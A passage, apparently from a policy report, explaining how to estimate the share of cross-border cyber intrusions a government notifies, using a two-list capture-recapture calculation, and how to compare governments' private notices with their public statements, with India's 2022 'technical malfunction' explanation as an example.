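**The share of incidents notified** is the hardest to measure, because nobody has a complete list of incidents. An assessor can estimate the total from two incomplete lists, as biologists do when they count fish. Suppose developers in A know of 30 intrusions into B, victims in B know of 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers found 12 of the victims' 20, or 60%, so they probably found about 60% of all intrusions. If their 30 are 60% of the total, the total is about 50. If A sent 15 notices, it reported 39% of the 38 known incidents but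 only about 30% of the likely total. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an intrusion more likely to be on the other. If both lists mostly contain the most obvious intrusions, the true total is above 50 and A reported less than 30% of it.

**Comparing accounts** means checking each government's private notices against its public statements, claim by claim. Outsiders will rarely see the private notices, so the two governments may have to do this together and publish only the number of discrepancies. Some differences are harmless, such as leaving a customer's name out of the public version. A changed account isn't necessarily dishonest either, because investigators learn more as they go. A government fails the check if it stated as fact something it did not yet know. India's explanation of a "technical malfunction" would have failed by August 2022, when its own inquiry blamed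 three officers. If the first statement had listed the cause as unknown, India would not have needed to correct it.
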